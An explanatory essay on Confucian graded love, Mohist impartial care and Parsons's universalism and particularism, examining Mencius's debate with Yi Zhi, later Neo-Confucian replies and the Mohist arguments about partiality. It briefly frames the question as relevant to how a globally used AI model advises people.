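# Confucian graded love, Mohist impartial care and national differences in partiality: which standard should a global AI apply?

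## What do graded love, impartial care, universalism and particularism mean?

Graded love and impartial care are two ancient Chinese accounts of how a person should divide concern between family and strangers. Confucians held that care should be strongest for close kin and weaken with distance, but still extend beyond the family. Mohists, the followers of the thinker Mozi, held that people should care for others as for themselves, and for others' families and states as for their own. Both accounts concern partiality, which means giving some people more weight, help or leniency because of their relationship to oneself. Sociologists have since asked a related question about whole societies, which is whether people apply the same rules to friends and strangers (universalism) or let the relationship change what the rules require (particularism). Partiality also matters for language models, which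 are AI systems trained on text, because a single model may advise people in dozens of countries on what they owe a parent, a friend or a stranger.

### The thinkers and their books

Confucius, Mozi and Mencius lived while the Zhou kingdom, which had once united much of northern and central China, was breaking up into warring states. The last and bloodiest part of this breakup, the Warring States period, ended in 221 BCE, when the state of Qin finished conquering the others. Its starting date is a convention that varies by source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohism* gives 479 BCE, Eno's annotated translation *Mencius* (2016) gives 453, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mozi* gives 403. Confucius died in 479, as the period began or shortly before it.

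Eno describes how, in these centuries, conscript infantry replaced aristocrats in chariots, and rulers who needed good generals and administrators began to hire able commoners. Birth and merit became competing claims to office, so whether a ruler should favour his own relatives was a practical political question. Many of the thinkers now classed as philosophers travelled from court to court offering advice on how to restore order.

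Little is certain about Mozi, or Master Mo, who taught in the later fifth century BCE. He may have been a carpenter, and in one story the king of Chu refuses to see him because of his low rank. His followers formed disciplined groups, some of which specialised in defending besieged cities. Mencius came about a century later; Eno dates his life to roughly 380 to 300 BCE. He was a renowned Confucian teacher who became an adviser to the king of Qi and resigned after Qi invaded a neighbouring state. People now set Confucians against Mohists over love of family in large part because of Mencius. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mozi's other ancient critics complained mostly about Mohist austerity, plain funerals and hostility to music. Mencius attacked the doctrine of impartial care itself, and many later Confucians followed him.

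Followers compiled the books of these men's teachings. The *Analects* collects brief passages with the words of Confucius and his disciples. Eno (2015), in *The Analects of Confucius*, translates its Chinese title, *Lunyu*, as "collated conversations". Disciples, or the disciples of disciples, compiled it in differing versions long after Confucius's death, and some scholars doubt whether much of it goes back to him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Confucius. The *Mencius* has longer speeches and debates, in seven books of two parts each, so "3A.5" means the fifth passage in the first half of book 3.

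The *Mozi* is the most mixed of the three. Of its original 71 short chapters, 18 are lost. Its core is ten "triads", each originally made up of three essays on a single doctrine, such as promoting the worthy or condemning military aggression. Most of these essays open with a formula crediting the teaching to "our Master Mozi", but no part of the book is presented as his own writing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Texts and Authorship* treats the essays as the work of an unknown number of anonymous followers. It is therefore safer to attribute their views to "the Mohists" than to Mozi himself.

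The *Mozi* presents impartial care in three versions, chapters 14 to 16. The sinologist A. C. Graham believed that the three versions of each Mohist doctrine came from three rival sects. Defoort (2005), in *The Growing Scope of Jian 兼*, instead reads the three chapters on impartial care as successive stages of one line of thought. Each chapter is about twice as long as the one before, and the moral demands grow from mostly not harming others in chapter 14 to supporting orphans and childless old people in chapter 16. The phrase *jian'ai*, which names the whole doctrine, occurs only once in the three chapters, near the end.

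### Graded love and impartial care

Humaneness (*ren*), also translated as "benevolence" or "humanity", is the central Confucian virtue of caring well for others. The Wabash Center, an American institute for teachers of religion, has published the objection that "humanity" misses the goodness that the Chinese word implies. On the same account, wisdom, reverence and filial piety are all ways of practicing humaneness. Filial piety (*xiao*) is devotion and service to one's parents. It is the clearest example of a special obligation, a duty owed to someone because of one's relationship with them.

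Mohists, like Confucians, praised humaneness, and their picture of a well-ordered society included kind fathers and filial sons. Both schools accepted that a son should look after his parents.

Graded love translates *ai you cha deng*, roughly "love has degrees". Passage 7A.45 of the *Mencius* describes these degrees for the *junzi*, the cultivated person whom Confucians took as their model. He loves his parents, treats people in general with humaneness, and cherishes things. In Eno's translation, he treats people "with humanity but not like parents", so he cares about strangers, but less than he cares about his parents. In 7A.15, Mencius equates every small child's love for its parents with humaneness, and adds that one need only extend it throughout the world. Extending feelings from kin to other people in this way is called *tui* (extension). The definition of graded love does not depend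 on the reasons Confucians had for thinking that morality must grow in this direction.

Graded love also differs from caring only for one's own. Mencius placed himself between two opponents, Yang Zhu and Mozi (7A.26). He gave Yang Zhu's motto as "act for oneself" and said Yang would not pluck out a single hair to profit the world, while Mozi would wear himself out from head to heel for it. Both descriptions are hostile, but they show how Mencius understood the dispute.

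No English translation of *jian'ai* is generally accepted. Defoort lists "universal love", "impartial caring", "concern for everyone", "inclusive care" and "co-love". Both halves of the term are hard to translate. *Jian* means "together" or "jointly" and suggests that everyone belongs within one whole, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers "inclusive care". "Inclusive" conveys that the care leaves nobody out, but not that everyone gets an equal amount. "Impartial" suggests equality, and it fits the formula in chapter 15, which asks people to regard others' families as they regard their own.

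*Ai*, the other half of *jian'ai*, can mean anything from strong affection to detached concern for someone's welfare. In Mohist writings it is usually closer to detached concern, so "universal love" wrongly suggests that the Mohists wanted people to feel for a stranger what they feel for a mother. Kim (2025), in *Human Value in the Later Mohist Texts*, objects to "universal" because, in the later parts of the *Mozi*, *jian'ai* excludes people who do serious harm, such as robbers. Kim still keeps the word "love", partly because "caring for" someone in English can mean doing things for them, and the Mohists had a separate word for that, *li* ("benefit").

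The distinction between caring about people and benefiting them matters more than which English word translates *jian'ai*. According to fragments in chapter 44 of the *Mozi*, one should care equally for everyone but benefit some people more than others, depending on the relationship. In *Mencius* 3A.5, a Mohist named Yi Zhi similarly holds that care has no degrees but that practice begins with those who are close. It is open to dispute whether the earlier essays already contain this view. Some scholars interpret the doctrine as milder still. According to *Loy on inclusive care and partial virtue*, a post on the blog Warp, Weft, and Way about the work of the philosopher Loy Hui-chieh, *jian'ai* did not require even equal feeling.

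The Mohists' word for the opposite of *jian* was *bie*, "exclusion", by which they meant disregarding other people entirely and so feeling free to hurt them. Graded love is not exclusion in this sense, so the two schools were closer than the usual contrast between family love and universal love suggests.

### Universalism and particularism

The modern pairing of universalism and particularism comes from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, author of *The Social System* (1951). It is one of his five "pattern variables", choices that, on his theory, a person has to make in any social situation. Others include how much emotion to invest and whether to pursue one's own interest or the group's. The encyclopedia.com entry *Parsons, Talcott* explains universalism versus particularism as a choice between general and emotional standards of judgment. That is a little loose, since a particularist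 need not be emotional. An official who coolly promotes a cousin, believing that cousins owe each other such things, is still making a particularist decision, because the family tie changes the standard applied.

McGraw Hill's *Integrative Efforts* notes that Parsons also used these choices to analyse the norms of entire cultures. Later researchers used surveys to test whether some nations lean further towards one side than others. *Universalism vs Particularism*, a set of University of Texas at Austin teaching slides that draws on the management writers Charles Hampden-Turner and Fons Trompenaars, describes merits and faults in both. Universalism at its best applies the law to the rich and powerful, but in excess it produces too many lawyers. Particularism at its best values what is personal and unique, but in excess it favours certain groups and promotes the abuse of power.

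Philosophers use "particularism" for a different idea, moral particularism, which is the view that there are no general moral principles. On this view, a consideration that favours an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or count against it. The two ideas are independent. A man who lives by the maxim "always put your brother first" is a particularist in Parsons's sense but not a moral particularist, because he is following a general principle. A moral particularist might look closely at a case and decide that the family tie has no bearing on it. Only Parsons's sociological sense is relevant to comparisons between friends and strangers.

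### Feeling, help and exemption from rules

People often fail to distinguish partiality in feeling from partiality in giving help. Suppose a woman's brother falls seriously ill. She shows partiality in feeling if she lies awake worrying about him but not about the equally sick man in the next bed. She shows partiality in giving help if she spends her leave at her brother's bedside and her savings on his treatment, though the same money might do more good for somebody else. The two usually go together, but a sister who no longer likes her brother may still pay his bills because she thinks she owes it to him.

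The brother recovers and applies for a job at the firm where she does the hiring. She can still help him by telling him about the vacancy and going over his application, which takes an evening of her own time. If she puts him ahead of a better candidate, she gives him a job that isn't hers to give. She exempts him from the rule that the best applicant gets the post, and that applicant and her employer lose out, though the two favours may look alike to her brother.

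Some months later her brother hits a pedestrian while driving at 50 miles an hour where the limit is 30, and she is the only witness. His lawyer tells her that he will escape serious consequences if she testifies that he was driving at 30. If she lies, she exempts her brother from the traffic law and herself from the duty to tell a court the truth. In the University of Texas at Austin slides, the driver is a friend, and the question is how much right the friend has to expect the false testimony.

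Many people would sit at the bedside but refuse to find him the job or lie in court. Others would also find him the job, perhaps because everyone they know got work through relatives, but would still not lie. Both positions are consistent, because approving of one kind of partiality does not commit anyone to approving of the others.

We can classify the ancient schools in the same way. Graded love endorses partiality in feeling and in help. The later Mohists wanted equal care and accepted unequal help, but rejected partiality in public office. In the essays on promoting the worthy, Mohists condemn rulers who appoint relatives and favourites regardless of ability. A Mohist could therefore nurse his sick brother but still refuse to make him a minister. How far Confucians would go to shield a relative from the law is a separate and much harder dispute.

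Parsons's distinction is about rules and leaves open how much a stranger's welfare should count. Universalism about rules means applying the same rules to friends and strangers. Universalism about concern means giving a stranger's welfare the same weight as that of a relative, friend or compatriot. The woman who refuses to give her brother the job or lie for him, but leaves him everything in her will, is a universalist about rules and not about concern. Her choices are consistent because the rules she keeps limit what she may do to anybody, such as cheating an applicant or misleading a court, and within those limits she may spend her time and money on whom she likes. A rule can also favour kin while binding everyone alike. "Parents must feed their own children first" applies to every parent, yet a parent who obeys it does not give all children equal weight.

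The reverse combination is less common, but someone could weigh every person's welfare equally and conclude that everyone does best in a society where friends cover for each other. Asking people whether they would lie for a friend therefore measures something different from asking how they would divide money between a friend and a stranger, and a country's answers to one question may not predict its answers to the other.

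The same distinction helps clarify how much impartial care demands. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds support for three readings in the core chapters of the *Mozi*. The mildest requires people to refrain from harming strangers just as they refrain from harming their own circle. This is universalism about rules, and a Confucian could accept it without giving up graded love. The intermediate reading requires people to help strangers in urgent need as much as they would help family or friends. A believer in graded love could accept only part of this, because he agrees that a neighbour's starving child has a claim on him but not that the claim equals his own child's. The strictest reading requires people to try to benefit strangers as much as their own circle, which is universalism about concern carried into action.

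## Why did Confucians make love of family the root of morality?

Confucians defended graded love with an account of how people become good. A child loves its parents first, and a humane adult has extended that love to other people. This account conflates three claims that need separate arguments: that people learn to care in the family, that they can't sustain care if they try to give it equally to everyone, and that kin deserve more than strangers. Only the third claim contradicts impartial care outright, and Mencius's best-known Mohist opponent seems to have agreed that care begins with family.

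### From parents to strangers

The earliest statement of the view comes from Confucius's disciple Youzi in *Analects* 1.2. Youzi observes that young people who are filial and respectful rarely defy their superiors, and that people who dislike defying superiors never start rebellions. He concludes that a cultivated person works on the roots, and suggests that filial piety and respect for elders are the root of humaneness. His evidence concerns obedience more than kindness. A son who defers to his father may well defer to a magistrate, but he will not necessarily help a beggar.

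Youzi also leaves open what kind of root he means. Cheng Yi (1033–1107), a leader of the later revival called Neo-Confucianism, took him to mean the root of *practising* humaneness. Cheng Yi held that humaneness itself is part of human nature and that filial piety is only one of its expressions. On this interpretation, Youzi is telling people where to begin and does not address whether parents count for more than strangers.

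Mencius supported this advice with a theory of the mind. In 7A15 he says that people have some abilities without learning them and some knowledge without reflection. *Wang Yangming's Doctrine of the "Unity of Knowing and Acting"* translates these as "original ability" and "original knowing". His evidence is that all small children love their parents and, when they grow up, respect their elder brothers. "All" is too strong, since a neglected infant may become attached to a nurse, or to nobody. But most children love whoever brings them up, which is nearly enough to support the claim about development.

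The fullest example of extension is in 1A7. King Xuan of Qi had spared an ox on its way to slaughter because he could not bear its frightened look. Mencius points out that the king ignores the suffering his wars and taxes cause his subjects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Mencius breaks extension down into steps. A person starts from a case in which he already responds well (the ox), notices that another case (his subjects) is like it in the respect that matters, comes to feel the same compassion, and acts on it. Mencius then applies the method to the family. The king should treat the elderly of his own family as their age requires and extend this treatment to the elderly of other families, and do the same for the young.

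It is not obvious how noticing a likeness produces a feeling. The king could agree that a conscript's fear resembles the ox's and still feel nothing for the conscript. The philosopher David Nivison raised this problem in 1980, and interpreters have discussed it since. Mencius thought that most people need enough food, safety from violence and moral education before extension can succeed, and that becoming a sage also takes great individual effort.

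In 2A6 Mencius imagines someone who suddenly sees a child about to fall into a well. He says anyone would feel alarm and compassion, and not in order to win over the child's parents, gain a good name or stop the noise of its crying. He calls this reaction the "sprout" of humaneness. The child is someone else's, and the king's compassion was for an ox, so Mencius's two most famous examples of natural compassion both begin outside the family. This seems to conflict with the idea that all care grows out of love for parents. One way to reconcile them is to distinguish sudden alarm, which would move almost anyone to save the child, from the years of steady care needed to raise it, which usually come from its family.

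Extending care beyond the family does not make it equal. The ranking of parents, people and things in *Mencius* 7A45 describes the fully developed character of a cultivated person, so good people do not outgrow it. Mencius gives no argument for the ranking there, and readers have mostly looked for one in his exchange with Yi Zhi.

### The debate with Yi Zhi

Yi Zhi was a Mohist who wanted to meet Mencius, and *Mencius* 3A5 is the only ancient record of him. Mencius first excused himself as ill, then argued with him through a go-between, Xu Bi. He began by accusing Yi Zhi of inconsistency. Mohists taught frugal funerals, and Yi Zhi presumably wanted to convert the world to them, yet he had buried his own parents lavishly. Mencius concluded that Yi Zhi had served his parents in a way he himself despised.

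Yi Zhi answered by quoting the Confucians' own classics, which praise ancient rulers for treating the people "as if they were tending a newborn babe". He took this to mean that love has no grades, though its practice begins with one's parents. The reply was clever because it used a Confucian text to support a Mohist conclusion and also gave him a reason to attend to his parents first. It explains the expense of their burial less well. If his love had no grades, giving his parents a lavish burial committed him to wanting equally lavish burials for everyone, which is the opposite of what Mohists wanted.

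Mencius instead asked whether Yi Zhi truly believed that a man loves his brother's son no more than his neighbour's baby. He said the line about the newborn means only that a baby who crawls towards a well is not to blame. In Bryan Van Norden's translation, reproduced in Warp, Weft, and Way's *Episode 28 of This Is the Way*, this means that common people, like infants, need guidance to keep them from harm and wrongdoing. On that reading, the comparison would imply nothing about equal love.

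The question about the nephew is weaker than it looks, because it concerns what people feel. Yi Zhi could accept that uncles are fonder of their nephews and still hold that the neighbour's baby matters just as much. He might not even have been talking about affection, since *ai* in Mohist writing usually means concern for someone's welfare.

Mencius then said that Heaven gives things one root when it produces them, while Yi Zhi gives them two. Commentators have discussed this remark for two thousand years. He went on to tell a story about people in ancient times who threw their parents' bodies into ditches instead of burying them. When the sons later passed by, they saw foxes eating the corpses and flies sucking at them. Sweat broke out on their foreheads and they could not look. Mencius says the sweat came from their innermost hearts and was not for others to see. The sons went home for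 baskets and spades and covered the bodies. If they were right to do so, Mencius argued, then dutiful sons and humane people must also be right to bury their parents. Yi Zhi looked lost for a while, then said he had taken the point.

The story gives a plausible origin for burial. The philosopher Dan Robins notes in Warp, Weft, and Way's *Normative Theory in the Mencius* that it doesn't support lavish burial, since the sons only shovel earth over the dead, a far more modest funeral than any the Mohists proposed. The story also doesn't compare parents with strangers. Mencius never asks how the sons would have felt if they had found a stranger's body in the ditch, and many people would bury a stranger too.

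### What are the two roots?

The oldest surviving explanation is by Zhao Qi, who edited the *Mencius* in the second century CE. He says that each living thing comes from a single root, its own parents, but Yi Zhi gives other people's parents the same standing as his own, as if he had come from both. Zhu Xi (1130–1200), whose commentaries became Confucian orthodoxy, developed this idea and also applied it to Mozi. He argued that love starting from one root differs as it reaches other people, but that several roots side by side would give no reason for any difference. He joked that a man who saw his parents as no different from passers-by had ten million roots, not two. Even so, he gave Yi Zhi credit for putting his parents first in practice, and took this as a sign that Yi Zhi had kept his natural moral sense despite his doctrine.

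Yao (2024), in *What Is the "Similarity" of Humankind?*, objects that writers of Mencius's time seldom used the word for root, *ben*, to mean a cosmic source. Yao prefers Nivison's interpretation, that a root is a basis for moral guidance. On this reading, Yi Zhi has two roots because he takes guidance both from his heart, which moved him to honour his parents, and from doctrines unconnected to it, which required him to economise. Li Wei, whom Yao also discusses, identifies the second root as self-interest, arguing that Mohists expected people to love others in order to get something in return.

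Other interpreters think Mencius was accusing Yi Zhi of contradicting himself. The sinologist A. C. Graham identified the roots as two principles, equal concern for everyone and greater care for one's own family, and considered their conflict the central problem of Mohism. But equal concern need not conflict with helping some people first. A doctor who believes that all patients matter equally still has to begin with one of them, and may sensibly begin with the nearest.

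Xie (2022), in *One or Two Roots?*, connects the dispute to what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the dualism of practical reason. Sidgwick could find no way to reconcile pursuing everyone's happiness with rationally pursuing one's own. On Xie's account, Mozi has one root (impartial benefit) and Mencius has one (obligations to particular people), and only Yi Zhi is caught between the two. The parallel is loose, because Sidgwick's conflict is between morality and self-interest, and spending a fortune on one's parents' coffins is hardly self-interested.

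Robins reads the charge as a complaint about Mohist psychology, not an argument about right and wrong. On this reading, Mohists valued both filial piety and care for everyone but, unlike Youzi and Mencius, did not explain how the second could grow out of the first. Chris Fraser, replying in the comments, also finds in the passage the claim that a change in practice is right only if a strong and undivided motive from the heart drives it. He rejects the cruder idea that a strong urge makes an act right.

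Nivison's interpretation fits the passage best because it explains why Mencius went straight from the two roots to a story about sons whose bodies reacted before they had any doctrine of funerals. But it does not make Yi Zhi wrong, since people often use principles to correct their feelings, as a juror does when he pities the defendant but convicts him anyway. To condemn Yi Zhi, Mencius also has to show that the heart is the only proper source of moral guidance, and the story of the ditch does not show that.

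### Why did Mencius say that Mozi had no father?

Mencius was much ruder in 3B9, where he complained that the doctrines of Yang Zhu and Mozi filled the world. He said that Yang's "for oneself" amounts to having no ruler, that Mozi's impartial care amounts to having no father, and that a person with neither is a beast.

The podcast episode on *Warp, Weft, and Way* gives two readings of "no father". The charge may be about behaviour, meaning that Mohists neglect their fathers, or about attitude, meaning that a Mohist feeds and houses his father but regards him as he would any other old man. Zhu Xi made both complaints. He said that Mozi saw his relatives as the same as everyone else, and that nobody has the seven hands and eight feet needed to love so many people, when supporting one father decently is hard enough.

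The charge is unfair as a description of how Mohists taught people to behave, and some Chinese scholars said so long ago. Ding and Wu (2021), in *Interpretations of Mohism's "Impartial Love" in the Republic of China*, quote the eighteenth-century scholar Wang Zhong, who protested that Mozi had wanted every son under Heaven to honour his father. In the early twentieth century Zhang Taiyan at first called the accusation absurd, but he later sided with Mencius, arguing that impartial care is a duty for the ruler of a country and not for ordinary people. The charge is harder to dismiss as a claim about attitudes, but it then applies only to Mohists who wanted people to regard their fathers and strangers alike, and it is doubtful that many did.

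Ding and Wu report that Wang Zhixin, a Christian writer who hoped to link Mozi's teaching with Christian love, thought Mencius was so fierce because he narrow-mindedly wanted to establish his own school. Rivalry must have played some part, given Mencius's remark about how far the other doctrines had spread.

Lee (2023), in *Interstate Relational Ethics*, proposes that the real quarrel between Mencius and the Mohists was over war. Lee argues that Mencius expected the Warring States to find peace only under a single king, which in practice required a strong state to conquer the others, while Mohists condemned all attacks by one state on another. This would explain 7A26, where Mencius objects less to what Yang and Mozi believed than to their rigidity. He even criticises Zimo, who held to the middle ground between them, for doing so without *quan*, the weighing of circumstances. Mencius's example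 of *quan* is that a man may not normally touch his sister-in-law but should grab her hand if she is drowning. Lee thinks Mencius wanted to allow war as a similar exception.

That is plausible for 7A26, and Mencius did say that an attack on the troubled state of Yan could be legitimate, although he later denied having encouraged what the invading army did. It is less convincing for 3B9, where he accused Mozi of having no father when he could have accused him of betraying the people or prolonging the wars. In 3A5 he discusses nephews and funerals. Mencius thought that Mohists misunderstood the family, whatever else divided the two schools.

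### Do kin deserve more?

The development claim is the easiest to accept. Most people first receive care, and first learn to give it, from whoever brings them up. But where people learn something does not determine how they should use it later. Children learn to speak at home, and nobody concludes that they owe their mothers more truthfulness than they owe a court. Adults teach them to share with their brothers and sisters partly so that they will share with other children too.

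The motivation claim has two forms. The first is that most people cannot love a stranger's child as they love their own, so a morality that demanded it would fail. The *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, makes a similar complaint about Mozi's teachings in general, saying that Mozi may have been able to live by them but the rest of the world could not endure it. The second is Zhu Xi's point about hands and feet. Time and money are limited, so a man who tries to help everyone equally will help nobody much.

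The point about limited resources supports a division of labour, which an impartial person can accept. Lifeguards each watch their own stretch of beach because this saves more swimmers, not because the swimmers on one stretch matter more. A lifeguard whose stretch is empty should help on the next. If families are like this, parents should normally look after their own children, but a family with plenty to spare has no special reason to keep the surplus for itself.

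Mencius himself was suspicious of the excuse that people's feelings are limited. When King Xuan failed to care for his subjects, Mencius told him that he was unwilling rather than unable. Nobody can leap over the North Sea with Mount Tai under his arm, he said, but a man who says he cannot do a small service for an elder is merely unwilling. A Mohist could ask whether the same is true of a father who says he cannot care about his neighbour's child. Even if the father really could not, that would only excuse him. We may forgive a man who is too frightened to enter a burning house, but his fear does not weaken the claim of the people inside to be rescued.

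The justification claim therefore needs its own reasons, and Confucian texts suggest several. One is gratitude. In *Analects* 17.21 a disciple thinks three years is too long to mourn a parent, and Confucius replies that every child spends its first three years in its parents' arms. Gratitude is a good reason to do more for parents who were devoted. It gives less reason to favour a cousin, or a father who abandoned his family, and it would give an orphan strong duties to the stranger who raised her.

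A second reason appeals to Heaven. On Van Norden's interpretation of *Mencius* 3A5, as the Stanford Encyclopedia presents it, Heaven gives people a nature that cares more for relatives, so the doctrine of impartial care goes against the authority that Mohists claimed to follow. This argument would work against Mohists, provided that Heaven approves of everything in the nature it gives. Without Heaven, the argument shows only that people naturally favour their kin, and people naturally do many things they should not. Robins doubts that Mencius ever argued from human nature to what people ought to do, and thinks that his appeals to inner goodness show only that people are able to be good.

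Xie offers a third, that being someone's son or sister creates an obligation that doesn't have to be justified by general benefit. Many people believe this, and it may be true. But it mostly restates the justification claim, so it gives a Mohist who doubts that claim no reason to accept it.

Yi Zhi's position shows that the development and motivation claims do not entail the justification claim. He said that the practice of love begins with parents. He could also have accepted that people who skip this stage never learn to love anybody, and that most people will always find it easier to love their kin. He could still have believed that love should have no grades. The justification claim does not depend on the other two either. Someone who learned kindness in an orphanage, from people unrelated to her, might track down a brother and believe that she owes him more than she owes a stranger.

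One way to connect the claims is to argue that favouring kin sustains care and so benefits everybody in the long run. This would justify only as much partiality as is needed to sustain care. It would also base the case for family love on the benefit of all, which is the Mohists' own standard.

### One principle, many manifestations

The question came up again within Confucianism in the eleventh century. Zhang Zai (1020–1077) wrote the *Western Inscription*, a short and much-loved text in which Heaven is his father, Earth is his mother, and all people are his brothers and sisters. The sick, the disabled, and those without children or spouses are his brothers in distress. Yang Shi, a student of Cheng Yi, worried that this would lead readers to Mozi's impartial care. If every beggar is my brother, it is unclear why the brother I grew up with should come first.

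Cheng Yi replied in a letter that the *Western Inscription* teaches that principle is one but its manifestations are many (*li yi fen shu*), whereas Mozi has two roots and no distinctions. The word for manifestations, *fen*, also means a person's share or role. For example, a woman who cares about the old might nurse her own mother at home and give money to support other people's mothers. The same principle applies to both, but what it requires depends on her relationship to them. Cheng Yi warned that people who see only the distinctions become selfish and lose their humaneness, while people who see none love everyone alike and neglect what they owe to particular people.

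This position is better than a bare preference for relatives because it gives a Confucian grounds for criticising a man who does nothing for anyone outside his family. But Cheng Yi assumed that the many manifestations include giving more to kin. A Mohist could agree that mothers and strangers should receive different kinds of care and still hold that their welfare counts equally.

Wang Yangming (1472–1529), a leading critic of Zhu Xi's orthodoxy, faced the same problem from his student Lu Cheng. Cheng Yi's elder brother, Cheng Hao, had taught that a humane person regards Heaven, Earth and all things as one body. Lu Cheng asked why, in that case, Mozi's universal love did not count as humane. Wang answers by comparing humaneness to a tree, which begins as a sprout, then grows a trunk, then branches and leaves, and can sprout only because it has roots (*Lu Cheng's records in the Record of Instructions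 for Practice*, translated by Israel, 2023). Love between father and son and between brothers is the sprout, and humaneness to other people and the cherishing of things are the trunk, branches and leaves. Wang argues that Mozi regards his father and brothers as he regards strangers on the road, so his love has no starting point and, without roots, will die.

Comparing family love to a root works against someone who gives it no role at all. It does not work against Yi Zhi, who made family love the starting point. A grown tree still needs its roots, so adults may have to keep loving their parents in order to love anyone else. But this does not settle how much they should give to their household and how much to strangers.

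In a later conversation from the same collection, a student asked Wang why a great man who forms one body with all things should treat some as more important than others. Wang replied that the body is one, yet people use their hands and feet to shield their heads without slighting their hands and feet. Likewise, he said, people love both plants and animals but feed plants to animals, and love both animals and human beings but slaughter animals to feed their parents. He added that if a close relative and a stranger are both starving and there is only enough food to keep one alive, one should save the relative, and the heart can bear this because principle requires it.

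Unlike the tree analogy, the body analogy is meant to show that kin come first even when care is fully grown. But the head comes first because the whole body, including the hands, depends on it. The starving stranger does not depend on Wang's father and gets nothing from his survival. The stranger's own son, applying the same principle, would put the stranger first, whereas all parts of a body depend on the same head. Later Mohists had already seen this difficulty, if Lee is right about a passage on weighing harms in the *Mozi*. A man may sacrifice his finger to save his wrist because both are his, but, in Lee's illustration, he may not sacrifice a friend's leg to save his own toe. Wang would reply that relative and stranger do belong to one body, but that makes it harder to explain why one should always be the head and the other the hand.

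### What is left for strangers?

In Wang's example of the bowl of soup, both people stand to lose the same thing. Many people who reject graded love as a general rule would still let a son feed his mother first. Unequal cases, such as a choice between a parent's comfort and a stranger's life, are harder, and neither the comparison with the body nor the ranking in 7A45 settles them. A man can follow the ranking whether he spends nearly everything on his family and leaves a few coins for the poor, or gives the poor almost as much as he gives his family.

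In Mencius, private people owe strangers fairly little. He says in 4B29 that if members of your own household are fighting, you should rush to stop them with your hair undone, but if your neighbours are fighting, you may shut your door. In 2A6 he uses the child at the well to show that everyone feels compassion, but he does not say how much trouble or danger a passer-by must accept to save the child. Rulers and officials owe much more. Mencius also praises Yu in 4B29, the sage who controlled the floods, for feeling that if anyone drowned, he had drowned them himself. Much of the Confucian provision for strangers therefore depends on good government, and strangers under a bad king have to rely on the kindness of neighbours.

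Xie adds that Confucians do accept treating people equally in public matters and treating strangers alike, although Confucius's approval of fathers and sons who hide each other's crimes makes it unclear what counts as "public". Xie also concedes that graded love has no logical connection to love for everyone, and that it can hinder such love and produce nepotism. An official who learned to care by putting his brothers first may keep doing so when he hands out jobs.

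The sociologist Fei Xiaotong described Confucian relationships as a "hierarchical mode of association", and the philosopher Zhao Tingyang doubted that such an ethic could guide a modern society of strangers. Wang Zhongjiang (2024), in *Discussing the Relationship between Individual and Community*, thinks that such critics exaggerate the problem. He cites a Han dynasty story in which three disciples explain how they treat others. Zi Lu is good only to those who are good to him, Zi Gong tries to guide people who treat him badly, and Yan Hui is good to them regardless. Wang takes the story to show that Confucian ethics covers everyone. It does, but Confucius says that Zi Lu's answer suits uncultured foreign peoples, Zi Gong's suits friends and Yan Hui's suits family. Confucius thus assigns unconditional goodness to relatives, which largely fits Fei's description.

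In *Selections from the Writings of Wang Yangming*, Wang Yangming says that filial piety shows its full character only when a man loves his own father, the fathers of others and the fathers of all men. But he also holds that if there is only one bowl of soup, a man should give it to his own father.

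## What did the Mohists ask for, and do their arguments work?

In chapters 14 to 16 of the *Mozi*, the three chapters on impartial care, the Mohists wrote about sons who cheat their fathers, thieves, feuding noble houses and invading armies. They blamed all these evils on partiality and proposed impartial care as the cure. These chapters contain no case like Wang Yangming's choice between a starving relative and a starving stranger. Their arguments show that everyone deserves some concern, but not that everyone deserves the same amount, which the Mohists' best-known formula seems to ask for.

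### The cause of disorder

In chapter 14 the Mohists compare a wise ruler to a doctor, who must find the cause of an illness before he can cure it. They trace disorder to people's failure to care for one another. A son who cares for himself and not for his father harms his father for his own gain, and fathers do the same to sons. A thief cares for his own household and not for other households, so he robs them to enrich his own. The heads of noble houses and the rulers of states do the same to one another on a larger scale. The Mohists think nobody would rob a house or attack a state if people regarded other persons, households and states as they regard their own.

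The thief and the warring nobleman may both be acting for people they love, so neither is simply selfish. Defoort points out that many of the Mohists' contemporaries admired noblemen who won wealth and honour for their parents, ancestors and lords. The same people condemned thieves and unfilial sons, and the Mohists in effect challenged them to explain the difference. One could answer that a man who fights for his house is more like a devoted son than a selfish one, but Defoort finds nobody in the *Mozi* who says this.

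The Mohist diagnosis explains why a thief does not hold back, but not why he wants to steal, which may be because of hunger or debt. A ruler may also attack a neighbouring state because he expects it to attack him, however much he cares about its people. And impartial care is more than the problem requires, since some concern for outsiders, or a settled respect for rules, is enough to prevent most theft and invasion. A woman who loves her own children far more than her neighbour's can still be unwilling to rob her neighbour.

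In chapter 16 the Mohists restate the argument as a choice between two attitudes, *jian* and *bie*. They ask which attitude people who hate and injure others have, answer *bie*, and conclude that *bie* is wrong and *jian* is right. *Bie* here means excluding others from one's concern. W. P. Mei's translation, the English text in the Chinese Text Project's *Book 4*, renders it as "partiality", which wrongly suggests that the Mohists are condemning everyone who loves his family more than strangers. Chris Fraser, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Mohism, says that the Mohists never seriously considered a concern that covers everyone but varies in strength, as graded love does. He argues that if they meant to prove that people must care about others as much as themselves, they relied on a false dilemma.

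### The caretaker and the two rulers

Some critics in chapter 16 concede that impartial care may be good but doubt that anyone can use it. The Mohists reply with a thought experiment. A man is putting on his armour for a battle he may not survive, or setting out as an envoy to a distant state from which he may not return. He has to leave his parents, wife and children with one of two friends. One friend holds to *bie*. He says he cannot possibly care for a friend as he does for himself, and he leaves a hungry friend unfed and a dead one unburied. The other holds to *jian*, and looks after his friend as himself and his friend's parents as his own. The argument then runs as follows:

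1. The traveller wants his family to have food and protection while he is away.
2. The friend who practises impartial care will provide these things, and the friend who practises exclusion will not.
3. The traveller will therefore choose the impartial friend, even if he has always spoken against impartial care.
4. Anyone who rejects a doctrine in words but relies on it when he has to choose is contradicting himself.
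5. Critics of impartial care should therefore drop their objection.

The traveller's choice is easy only because the alternative is a man who would let a friend starve. Few people who love their own families best would do that. A believer in graded love would take in the traveller's children and feed them, perhaps after feeding his own, and the traveller might be content with that.

The traveller in the Mohists' argument might even prefer a caretaker who is partial to his family and puts them ahead of strangers. Suppose there is a famine while he is away. A caretaker with strictly equal concern for everybody would have to weigh the traveller's children against every other hungry child in the district, and might give their grain to a needier family. The Mohists avoid this difficulty by describing a man who is devoted to his friend, although their doctrine calls for impartial care for everybody.

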